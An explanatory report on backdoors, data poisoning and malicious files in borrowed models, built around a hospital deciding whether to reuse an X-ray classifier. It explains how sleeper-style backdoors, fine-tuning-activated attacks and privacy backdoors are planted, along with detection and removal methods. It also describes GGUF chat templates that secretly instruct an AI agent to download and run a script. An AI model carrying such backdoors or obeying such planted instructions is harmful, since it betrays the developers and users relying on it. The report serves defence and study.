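Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to remove a backdoor because clean examples have little to do with the backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several researchers from the earlier agent experiments, tested another kind of fine-tuning. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't train the model to ignore it, so the developer plants a second backdoor with a trigger of their own and trains the model to ignore that one, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too.

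In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the attacker's backdoors. Some of the others survived in part or in full, and in the rest the attacker's trigger set off the developer's action instead of the attacker's. When the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, the attacker's action never survived intact.

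The second step removed most of what was left. When the developer trained the model to continue its task as if the known trigger were absent, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the developer instead trained the model to acknowledge the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them, although the full procedure still brought 19 of 21 below the 5% mark. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a treated model, even though its answers were back to normal. It is unknown whether someone could revive a backdoor from such traces.

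This is the most encouraging result for developers with little data, because they can make the training examples themselves. For the hospital, it might mean putting its own marker on some scans, training the model to give a wrong answer when the marker appears, and then training that behaviour away. But the procedure hasn't been tested on an X-ray classifier. All the evidence comes from one language model, in experiments where the attackers hadn't prepared for the procedure.

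### Models that turn harmful after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also activate an attack. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models that behaved well when downloaded but misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attack needs no trigger phrase in the prompt, because the fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour.

The attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning in advance. While preparing the model, the attacker repeatedly copies it, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on general instructions, and measures how the copy behaves. The attacker then adjusts the original so that such copies misbehave while the original doesn't. Adding random noise to the weights during this process helps the attack work when a user's fine-tuning differs from the simulation.

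In one test, two tampered models had a hidden tendency to mention McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. They did this in 0.3% of their answers before fine-tuning, and in 48.3% and 43.8% after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on medical questions. One of them reached 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the models hardly ever mentioned McDonald's, because examples of ordinary answers to ordinary questions train the models directly against the hidden behaviour.

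A more serious version of the attack removed the model's safeguards. A tampered Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 92.1% after fine-tuning on medical questions. Fine-tuning also weakens safeguards in untampered models, but an untampered copy fine-tuned on the same data complied with only 22.5%.

In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the attack's success depended heavily on the user's fine-tuning settings, although they call it robust to the user's choices. With their standard settings, 43.6% of answers from a model fine-tuned on medical questions contained advertising, averaged over five runs. The figure fell to 8.8% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It fell to 4.8% at a fifth of the standard learning rate and to 0.6% at twice the standard rate. Still, an attacker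 who publishes a model needs only some of its users to choose settings under which the attack works. The attack takes more computation than an ordinary backdoor, and the researchers tested it only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

Their main advice is to test a model after fine-tuning as well as before. The hidden behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, and since it needs no trigger, ordinary use can reveal it. A developer who checks only the new task might still miss it. The hospital, for example, should rerun all its tests on the finished model instead of relying on other people's published results for the model it downloaded.

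### Borrowed weights that record private data

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how a different attack works: an attacker tampers with a model's weights so that fine-tuning stores individual examples of the developer's data in them, then recovers those examples later.

The idea rests on how a single unit in a network learns. A simple unit computes $h = \max(0, \, w \cdot x + b)$ from an input $x$, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. If only one example in a training step activates the unit, the step changes its weights and constant by

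$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \, x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta b = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Dividing the first change by the second gives $x$, the training example. The attacker made the original model and knows its starting values, so anyone who gives the attacker the fine-tuned weights also reveals the example.

Later training would normally degrade this record, so Feng and Tramèr designed units that shut down after storing one example and never change again. The probability that a unit shuts down is about $1 - 1/C$, where $C$ is the number of categories the model chooses between, or 99.9% for a model with a thousand categories.

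Feng and Tramèr tried this on an image model and on BERT, an older language model, and recovered dozens of training examples. The pictures were grey and slightly uneven but easy to recognise, and some of the sentences were nearly perfect. The tampering lowered the models' accuracy somewhat. They suggest that an attacker could make up for the loss by offering a larger and more capable model.

The hospital's X-ray classifier would be a difficult target. It has only two possible answers, so each storage unit has about an even chance of shutting down, and units that stay open can ruin the model's training. For this reason, Feng and Tramèr kept the number of storage units below the number of answers in most of their tests on larger models. They also assumed that the user trains all the weights. The danger is greater for a developer who trains a model to sort private documents or pictures into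 many categories and then publishes it.

Keeping the finished weights private prevents the attacker from reading stored examples directly, but Feng and Tramèr also built a tampered model that lets anyone who can query it learn whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. If that data came from a clinic for a single disease, a record's presence would disclose a diagnosis. Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), presents a simpler way to make this kind of leak more precise and reports that it works on most common kinds of pre-trained image and language model.

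Developers with sensitive records sometimes use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the weights, and so mathematically bounds how much can leak. Many developers choose loose settings because untampered models usually leak far less than the bound allows. Feng and Tramèr found that a tampered model can leak nearly as much as the bound allows, so those settings are unsafe when the model comes from an untrusted source.

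Malicious code in a model's files can make the model leak a developer's fine-tuning data more reliably than tampered weights can. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, used such code to make a language model memorise passwords and similar secrets from a developer's private data. The attacker could recover more than 98% of them by querying the fine-tuned model, even though the developer had trained offline and with LoRA. Nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models they surveyed on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model. A developer can avoid this attack by choosing a model that doesn't require supplied code.

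### When clean data helps to create a backdoor

Clean data can also help create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), poisoned fine-tuning examples that did almost nothing by themselves produced a working backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind. The starting model in these experiments was clean.

The researchers' simplest test used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After fine-tuning, the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they repeated the training with 9,000 additional images of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch,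 the figure rose to 60.5%.

In the first training set, every 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to predict 7 from the digit's shape, the patch, or a combination. The added clean images ruled out shape alone, which left the patch as the explanation. When 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 were added instead, the figure fell to 6.2%, so the effect of the clean images wasn't due to the amount of data.

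They found the same pattern in language models, using number lists like those in Cloud and colleagues' study of subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the tests with other names or no name.

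Clarke and colleagues offer a formula for the share $T$ of the hidden trait that the student picks up:

$$T = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q \, n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a$ = 50 and $c$ = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, $T$ is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. It stays at 3% with any number of unrelated clean examples ($q$ = 0).

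In the experiments, too, the clean examples generally had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the ordinary number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in the number experiment, however much clean data there was. The formula doesn't explain why one of the two language models learned the trait without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

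This could matter to a hospital that combines data from different sources. Suppose a batch of falsified X-rays all carry the same small mark. A developer might train a test model on that batch alone, find no backdoor and accept the batch. The hospital's own 2,000 scans show the same kind of picture without the mark, so adding them could provide the contrast a model needs to learn the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues used small models and data they had poisoned themselves, and didn't test medical images. Their results still give the hospital a reason to test the model it trains on the full mixture, even if each source seemed harmless separately. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a standard template, before combining datasets, but they haven't tested this.

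### How much clean data is enough

None of these experiments shows how many clean examples a developer needs before considering a borrowed model safe. Hand-edited weights lost their backdoor after one pass over 3,158 images, but backdoors trained into the same kind of network took longer to remove. Bober-Irizar and colleagues plotted that decline but didn't say how many passes would be enough. In the agent experiments, a backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples. Training from scratch removes any backdoor stored in the weights, but the hospital would lose everything it hoped to gain by borrowing them.

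These researchers did not test a case like the hospital's. The hospital has fewer images than the smallest fine-tuning set in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, and it would probably use a low learning rate or train only the last layer, either of which should help a backdoor survive. But X-rays differ more from ImageNet's photographs than Belgian signs do from German ones, so fine-tuning might have to change the weights more, which could help remove the backdoor. It is unknown which of these effects would be stronger.

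The researchers could measure how much the backdoor weakened because they had planted it and knew the trigger. The hospital doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one, and the model's accuracy on clean scans would be much the same whether or not fine-tuning had removed a backdoor.

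## Whether a developer with little data can detect a bad component

The hospital could check for tampering instead of hoping that fine-tuning has removed it. Some checks examine the downloaded file or its accompanying records and require no scans. Others run the model on clean scans, which the hospital also needs for training.

### File scanners and safer formats

File scanners can detect malicious code that runs when a model is loaded, but not backdoors the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as the first line of defence against such code and presents a separate tool for detecting poisoned weights.

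Developers can avoid much of the risk by choosing a file format that cannot hold commands. Safetensors and GGUF files contain only numbers and descriptive fields in a fixed layout, whereas a pickle file contains commands for rebuilding Python objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and one of the files had 7.2 million downloads a month. A hospital that refused pickle files would therefore give up some reputable models, but at most 9.3% of these repositories.

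If the hospital accepts pickle files, it depends on scanners that raise many false alarms. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, which compares the functions a file calls with lists of safe and dangerous ones. Benign models sometimes need the same functions as malicious ones, and PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models, including all 21 files in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Fickling, a stricter scanner that accepts only functions on its safe list, flagged nearly every benign file it could read. A developer who gets false alarms for one in four benign models will probably start to ignore the alarms.

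Scanners also miss some attacks. Qin and colleagues compared three scanners. None could examine files that packed their commands in an unexpected way, and one, ModelScan, missed every file that disguised which function it was calling. Their own scanner, DITTO, works through a file's instructions in order without carrying out the dangerous ones, then assesses whether the instructions make sense as part of loading a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. They assembled the benchmark themselves, so DITTO may do worse against attackers who have studied it.

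A restricted loader instead refuses any operation that isn't on an approved list. This is safer than scanning but less convenient. One such loader, PickleBall, failed to open 51 of 252 benign models. A safe format or loader also covers only the weights, so it doesn't protect the hospital when a model requires it to run the publisher's code as well.

All these tools work equally well for a hospital with 2,000 scans and one with two million.

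### Signatures and bills of materials

A valid signature can help the hospital interpret a scanner's alarm, though it doesn't show that a file is harmless. If PickleScan flags a file that Nvidia has signed, the alarm is probably false. If the file is unsigned and comes from a week-old account, the same alarm is a good reason to delete it.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. For a model, it would name the datasets, the parent models and the training code, ideally with a fingerprint of each. It is most useful after somebody has discovered a problem. If researchers announced that a public X-ray dataset contained falsified scans, a hospital with a bill of materials for each of its models could find out in minutes which ones were trained on that dataset. Without those records, the hospital would have to ask whoever trained the models and rely on their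 memory.

The list's accuracy depends on the publisher. Many uploaders on Hugging Face leave out a model's parent or give its dataset the meaningless name "imagefolder", and a required form would not by itself make them more careful. A publisher who signs the list takes responsibility for it, but could still be lying or mistaken. The hospital can at least keep its own list of the exact version and fingerprint of everything it downloads, which takes almost no effort and needs no data.

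### What test accuracy can reveal

The hospital has to run or analyse the model to learn anything about the weights themselves. The obvious test is to give it scans with known answers and count the mistakes, which measures ordinary performance well but is a very poor way to find a backdoor.

Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one input per million. The probability that a test set of $n$ inputs contains it at least once is

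$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.000001)^n$$

If a trigger appears by chance in one in a million inputs, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it. The developer would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance. If one of the 10,000 inputs did contain the trigger, the wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the developer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by chance, and then no number of ordinary test inputs is enough.

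*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the firm has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it can sell this service to applicants.

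The hospital has far fewer test cases than the bank. If it sets aside 400 of its 2,000 scans for testing and a fault never appears in them, it can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 0.75% of scans. With so few test cases, the hospital could also miss poisoning that has no trigger. Suppose 100 of the 400 scans show a collapsed lung and the model finds 90 of them. The margin of error on that 90% detection rate is about six percentage points either way, so the hospital could easily fail to notice if altered labels had lowered the true rate from 90% to 85%.

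The developer could also add marks to its scans and see whether the model's answers change. This is worth doing for a few obvious candidates, but there are too many possible marks to try them all. A square of four by four pixels can go in 48,841 places on a 224 by 224 image, the usual input size for ResNet-50, and its pixels can be coloured black or white in 65,536 ways, which makes 3.2 billion combinations. Trying each one on a single scan would take 37 days at 1,000 images a second, and the real trigger might be larger or grey.

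### Reconstructing a trigger

Using the model's gradients to search for a trigger is much faster than trying every possible mark. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The method relies on the idea that a trigger is a small change that makes the model assign any picture to the attacker's chosen category. In a clean model, it should take a large change to get every picture classified as, for example, a stop sign.

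The method works in four steps.

1. Choose one category $t$ as the attacker's possible target. Describe a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. A picture $x$ then becomes $x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$.

2. Put the candidate on many clean pictures and run them through the model. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust $m$ and $\Delta$ to minimise

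$$\sum_x L\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lvert m \rvert$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's answer and $\lvert m \rvert$ is the total of the mask's values. The first term falls as more pictures get the answer $t$, and the second keeps the mask small.

3. Repeat the search for every other category, which gives one candidate trigger per category.

4. Compare the sizes of the candidates. If one is much smaller than all the others, it is probably a real trigger, and its category is the attacker's target.

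A developer who has reconstructed the trigger can block inputs that contain it or train the model to ignore it. The reconstructed trigger may look slightly different from the original, but that matters little if it has the same effect.

The search requires correctly labelled clean pictures. With too few of them, it may find a pattern that works only on those pictures. The search also works only if most categories are not targets, since otherwise no candidate would stand out. The hospital's model has just two answers, "collapsed" and "not collapsed", so the final step would have only two sizes to compare, and one will nearly always be smaller, even in a clean model. The hospital could compare the result with those of similar models that it knew to be clean, but with such models it would not need to borrow this one.

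Neural Cleanse and its early successors also look for a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that such methods fail when the trigger is a change in the style of the whole image. On an X-ray, the trigger might be a slight shift in contrast, similar to the variation that already exists between scanners.

### Removing a backdoor with a few clean examples

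A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without first finding out whether one exists. Fine-Pruning, an early method, deletes the units that contribute least on clean images, because a backdoor may depend on units that such images seldom activate. It then fine-tunes the rest of the model.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that works without deleting any part of the model. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean pictures in the ordinary way, and this copy becomes the teacher. The developer then fine-tunes the original model, the student, on the same pictures to give the right answers and to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher does.

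To compare the responses, the software makes an attention map at several depths of the network. At each position in the picture, it adds up the squared outputs of all the units that respond there. The student's total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta \sum_k \lVert a_k^{\text{teacher}} - a_k^{\text{student}} \rVert$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $a_k$ is the attention map at depth $k$, scaled to a standard size, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second goal.

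Li and colleagues tested six attacks on small networks and gave each defence 5% of the clean training data. The table shows the averages.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Neural attention distillation | 7.2% | 80.8% |

Five of the six attacks used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures, so 5% of the data was 2,500 pictures. With that amount, 7% of attacks still worked after neural attention distillation. With 20% of the data, or 10,000 pictures, the method reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero. The remaining risk therefore grows as the clean data shrinks, and the hospital has only 2,000 scans in total, fewer than the 5% sample.

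The average of 7.2% also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. One attack still succeeded 19.6% of the time, and Li and colleagues set $\beta$ differently for each attack, which is difficult for a developer who doesn't know what the attack is. Ordinary fine-tuning may also have done better than a hospital could expect, because it started at a high learning rate and used pictures that were randomly cropped, flipped or partly covered. Li and colleagues suggest that some of these changes resembled the triggers and trained the network to ignore them.

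Attackers can design backdoors to survive a developer's defences. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoor that withstood pruning, retraining and input filtering in tests that included MRI scans and electrocardiograms.

More recent removal methods are mostly for language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) returns to pruning and reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) uses much the same approach as Huang and colleagues, planting known triggers and then training away their effects. This reduced attack success to an average of 4.41% and kept the model's ordinary performance within 0.5% of the original.

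### Detectors that need no clean data

A developer with very few examples would ideally use a detector that examines a model's weights and needs no examples. Researchers have built several such detectors and reported excellent results. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), from CISPA, a German information security research centre, tested them on more than 30,000 models with common types of backdoor. Existing methods failed on most pre-trained models, which are the models a small developer downloads.

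The researchers improved the existing detectors, but serious weaknesses remained. They then built a new detector that also uses convergence speed, roughly how fast an optimisation settles on an answer. It outperformed the earlier ones, but the researchers still conclude that the problem needs more work. They mainly warn that detectors can create a false sense of security. A hospital that got a clean result from one of the older detectors would have learned very little, and might take fewer precautions afterwards.

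Some researchers aim for a middle course. *DeBackdoor* (2025), for example, is a detection framework for developers who have limited data.

### Scanning language models for triggers

A developer with little data can also check a language model, because language models memorise parts of their training data and can be induced to repeat them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used this to build a scanner that needs only the model's files and some generic prompts.

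The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It repeats this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the attacker's training examples, including the trigger, because they have memorised these more strongly than clean examples. The scanner then searches the 510 outputs for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.

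In the third step, it puts each candidate string $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma \, L_{\text{attn}} + \delta \, L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta \, L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string inside the network. A real trigger lowers it, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the model is about to give a fixed response. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. All three should be low for a real trigger, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set their relative weights. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates drastically changes the model's behaviour.

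Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner for backdoors on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it identified 36 of them. It also identified five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it are often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model they tried, one piece of a five-piece trigger worked about half the time.

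This check is unusually convenient for a developer with little data, since the test for fixed responses used only 27 handwritten questions. But 13 clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem for a hub. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner caught 88% of those, only about 8% of the models it flagged would have one. False alarms would be less of a burden for a single developer, who could choose another model, than for a hub that had to investigate thousands of flagged ones.

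The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. Its last step also needs a way to measure the bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built measures only for repeated responses and insecure code. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several protections. It hasn't tested the scanner on models that process images, so the scanner can't help with the hospital's X-ray classifier.

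Triggers based on a topic or meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that a model will leak its trigger, using a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that set it off, such as a certain year. They succeeded with simple backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

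In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found one, and instead kept finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

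A much simpler method found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tried about 24,000 tokens on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. But Hughes and colleagues had included the planted trigger among the candidates, whereas a real defender would have to guess it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a two-token trigger has about a billion possibilities.

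No method in the tests reliably found every backdoor. Some of the models had become easy to jailbreak in general, and a developer could take this as a sign that something was wrong even if the trigger remained unknown. Earlier work showed that detection depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model on poisoned data, so a detector that does well on one researcher's backdoors may miss another's.

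### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better detectors will presumably close some of these gaps, but detection has a mathematical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain backdoors, no detector that runs in a feasible amount of time can tell the altered model from a clean one. They have separate results for detectors that can only query a model and for detectors that can examine its weights.

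The result about queries applies to any classifier. It assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The attacker adds a component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's answer.

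Only the attacker has the secret key, which makes it possible to give any input a valid signature by changing it slightly. Someone who only submits inputs and reads the answers therefore has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help, because each new input needs a new signature.

The result about weights is stronger but much narrower. It concerns networks of the form

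$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left( \sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big) \right)$$

The numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the prescribed training but draws the random numbers from a special distribution with a secret pattern in it. Adding the secret to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, and so reverses the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from genuinely random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are right, even somebody with all the weights and training data could not detect the backdoor.

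Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted maker must accept some risk of a backdoor. This supports the strictest view of reuse, because it implies that no test can fully replace knowing how a model was made.

These results do not show that backdoors in ordinary models are undetectable. The hospital has the weights of its ResNet-50, so it can do more than the result about queries covers. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who inspects the network, although they think an attacker could sometimes disguise it. The result about weights covers networks whose first layer stays random, whereas training changes every layer of a ResNet-50. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also doubt that backdoors planted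 by poisoning data would meet their definition of undetectability.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a result that favours the defender when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if training teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could learn that rule by running the same training procedure, so the attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule too complicated for the defender to learn.

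Kaneko tested this on four language models, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than guessing.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the hospital has none. In another experiment, Kaneko used an older search method to obtain examples from the model itself. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings of text. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, the method usually failed. Kaneko also gave the search the response the attacker wanted. The theorem doesn't apply to a publisher who edits the weights directly.

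Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The hospital could add random noise to several copies of each scan and average the model's answers. If the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the trigger stops working. This needs no training data, but it lowers accuracy somewhat, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

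### Screening the training data

Having a radiologist reread all 10,000 scans in the public dataset would cost the hospital $25,000, while a random sample of 200 would cost $500. If somebody has changed 300 labels, the sample has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. If only 50 labels have been changed, the chance falls to 63%. Radiologists also disagree with some labels that nobody has changed, so the hospital would have to look for a pattern, such as errors that nearly all go in the same direction.

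The hospital could do better by training a model on its own 2,000 scans alone and using it to choose which borrowed labels to check. If this model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the false labels, its predictions would differ from about 270 of the 300 false labels and about 970 of the 9,700 true ones. A radiologist could read those 1,240 scans for $3,100 and find nine tenths of the false labels. With fewer scans of its own, the hospital might get a model that is right only 75% of the time. The radiologist would then have to read 2,650 scans, for $6,625, to find 225 false labels.

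This procedure can also catch scans that carry a trigger and a false label, since the hospital's model was not trained on the trigger. But if the model starts from pre-trained weights with a backdoor for the same trigger, its predictions will match the false labels. An attacker could also leave the labels correct and alter only the images, which a comparison of labels would miss.

Nobody can read all the text in a large language dataset, so developers rely on automatic filters. An attacker could have a language model write harmful training examples, run them through the filter and rewrite any that it rejects. After enough attempts, some examples might pass the filter and still have the harmful effect.

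If a developer uses a well-known screening tool, an attacker can privately test a bad component against the same tool and revise it until it passes. A tool that outsiders cannot query is harder to get past, but few small developers could build their own. Some harmful data may also contain nothing that a screening tool can detect. Cloud and colleagues, for example, used lists of numbers to pass a liking for owls from one model to another.

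### How scarcity affects each check

| Check | What it can catch | Clean examples the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| File scanner or safe format | Load-time attacks | None |
| Signature | Replaced files and impostors | None |
| Bill of materials | Components already known to be bad | None |
| Accuracy test | Common faults | Hundreds for large faults, millions for rare triggers |
| Trigger reconstruction | Small, fixed triggers in models with many categories | A set of labelled examples |
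| Neural attention distillation | Removes many backdoors without detecting them | 2,500 left about 7% of attacks working; 10,000 left almost none |
| Microsoft's scanner | Fixed triggers in language models | None beyond generic prompts |
| Label screening | False labels in a borrowed dataset | Enough to train a model of one's own |

For a hospital with an image classifier, the checks that need no data do almost nothing about learned backdoors, except for data-free detectors, which are still unreliable. The other checks must all use the same 2,000 scans. The hospital can measure accuracy and search for a trigger with one set of scans, because neither changes the model. But it can't fairly test the resulting model on scans it used for fine-tuning or neural attention distillation. If it reserves 400 scans for testing, it has 1,600 left for training, or 3.2% of the size of CIFAR-10's training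 set.

A model hub or a group of hospitals could get around this by pooling clean scans and testing each popular model once for everybody. Five hospitals of this size could pool 10,000 scans, but they would have to agree on what to test and share records that privacy rules may protect. Pooling would still leave them far short of the three million test inputs needed to encounter a one-in-a-million trigger by chance.

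## How often shared models and datasets are attacked

Pooling scans to test popular models makes sense only if someone is likely to have tampered with one. Several teams have counted malicious models on Hugging Face, and their results range from about 1.5 to more than 400 per million, mostly because they looked for different things at different times. Load-time attacks, impersonation of a known publisher, and learned backdoors need separate estimates, because evidence that one is common is not evidence about the others.

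### Malspark's scan of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models still online. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that they had 2,428 downloads between them by the next day. The rate is

$$\frac{5}{3{,}273{,}389} \approx 1.5 \text{ per million}$$

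All five were GGUF files, a format that many people use to run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. One account had published three models whose templates added a fake instruction when the user's message contained a certain phrase. The instruction, invisible in the chat window, was for an AI agent with access to the computer to download and run a script. A second account, Mir2k, had attached a remote-control program to the end of two model files, in a part that the software running the model ignores. On the day of the scan, the account changed the templates so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to copy. Running the command would have started the hidden program.

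These attacks are counted with load-time attacks because the harmful part was text and program code rather than the learned weights, although nothing malicious ran when someone opened the model. Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when their downloads had reached 2,807, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models as of January 2026. He called template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk", but two accounts were exploiting it ten months later.

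### What the figure leaves out

Hugging Face removes malicious models when someone reports them, so a scan on a single day finds only those still online. The number online at once is roughly the number uploaded per day multiplied by the number of days each one stays up. If malicious models typically stayed up for three days, five online at once would imply about 600 uploads a year. This estimate is very rough, since two accounts uploaded all five and nobody knows how long malicious models typically stay up, but a single-day scan can clearly find far fewer than are uploaded in a year.

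The result also depends on the day. On 29 and 30 November, attackers were setting up pages that offered fake cheating tools for the game Roblox and led visitors to password-stealing software. The security company JFrog linked this campaign to 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for hosting demonstrations, and at least 201 model repositories, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Adding all 201 repositories to Malspark's count would raise the rate from 1.5 to 63 per million, although some of them were empty.

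Malspark's five cases all involved tampering specific to GGUF files or to templates, and most repositories contain no GGUF file. Hodgkinson counted 156,838 GGUF models in January, so five cases is about 32 per million, or somewhat less if the number of models has grown since. A learned backdoor would not have appeared in Malspark's count.

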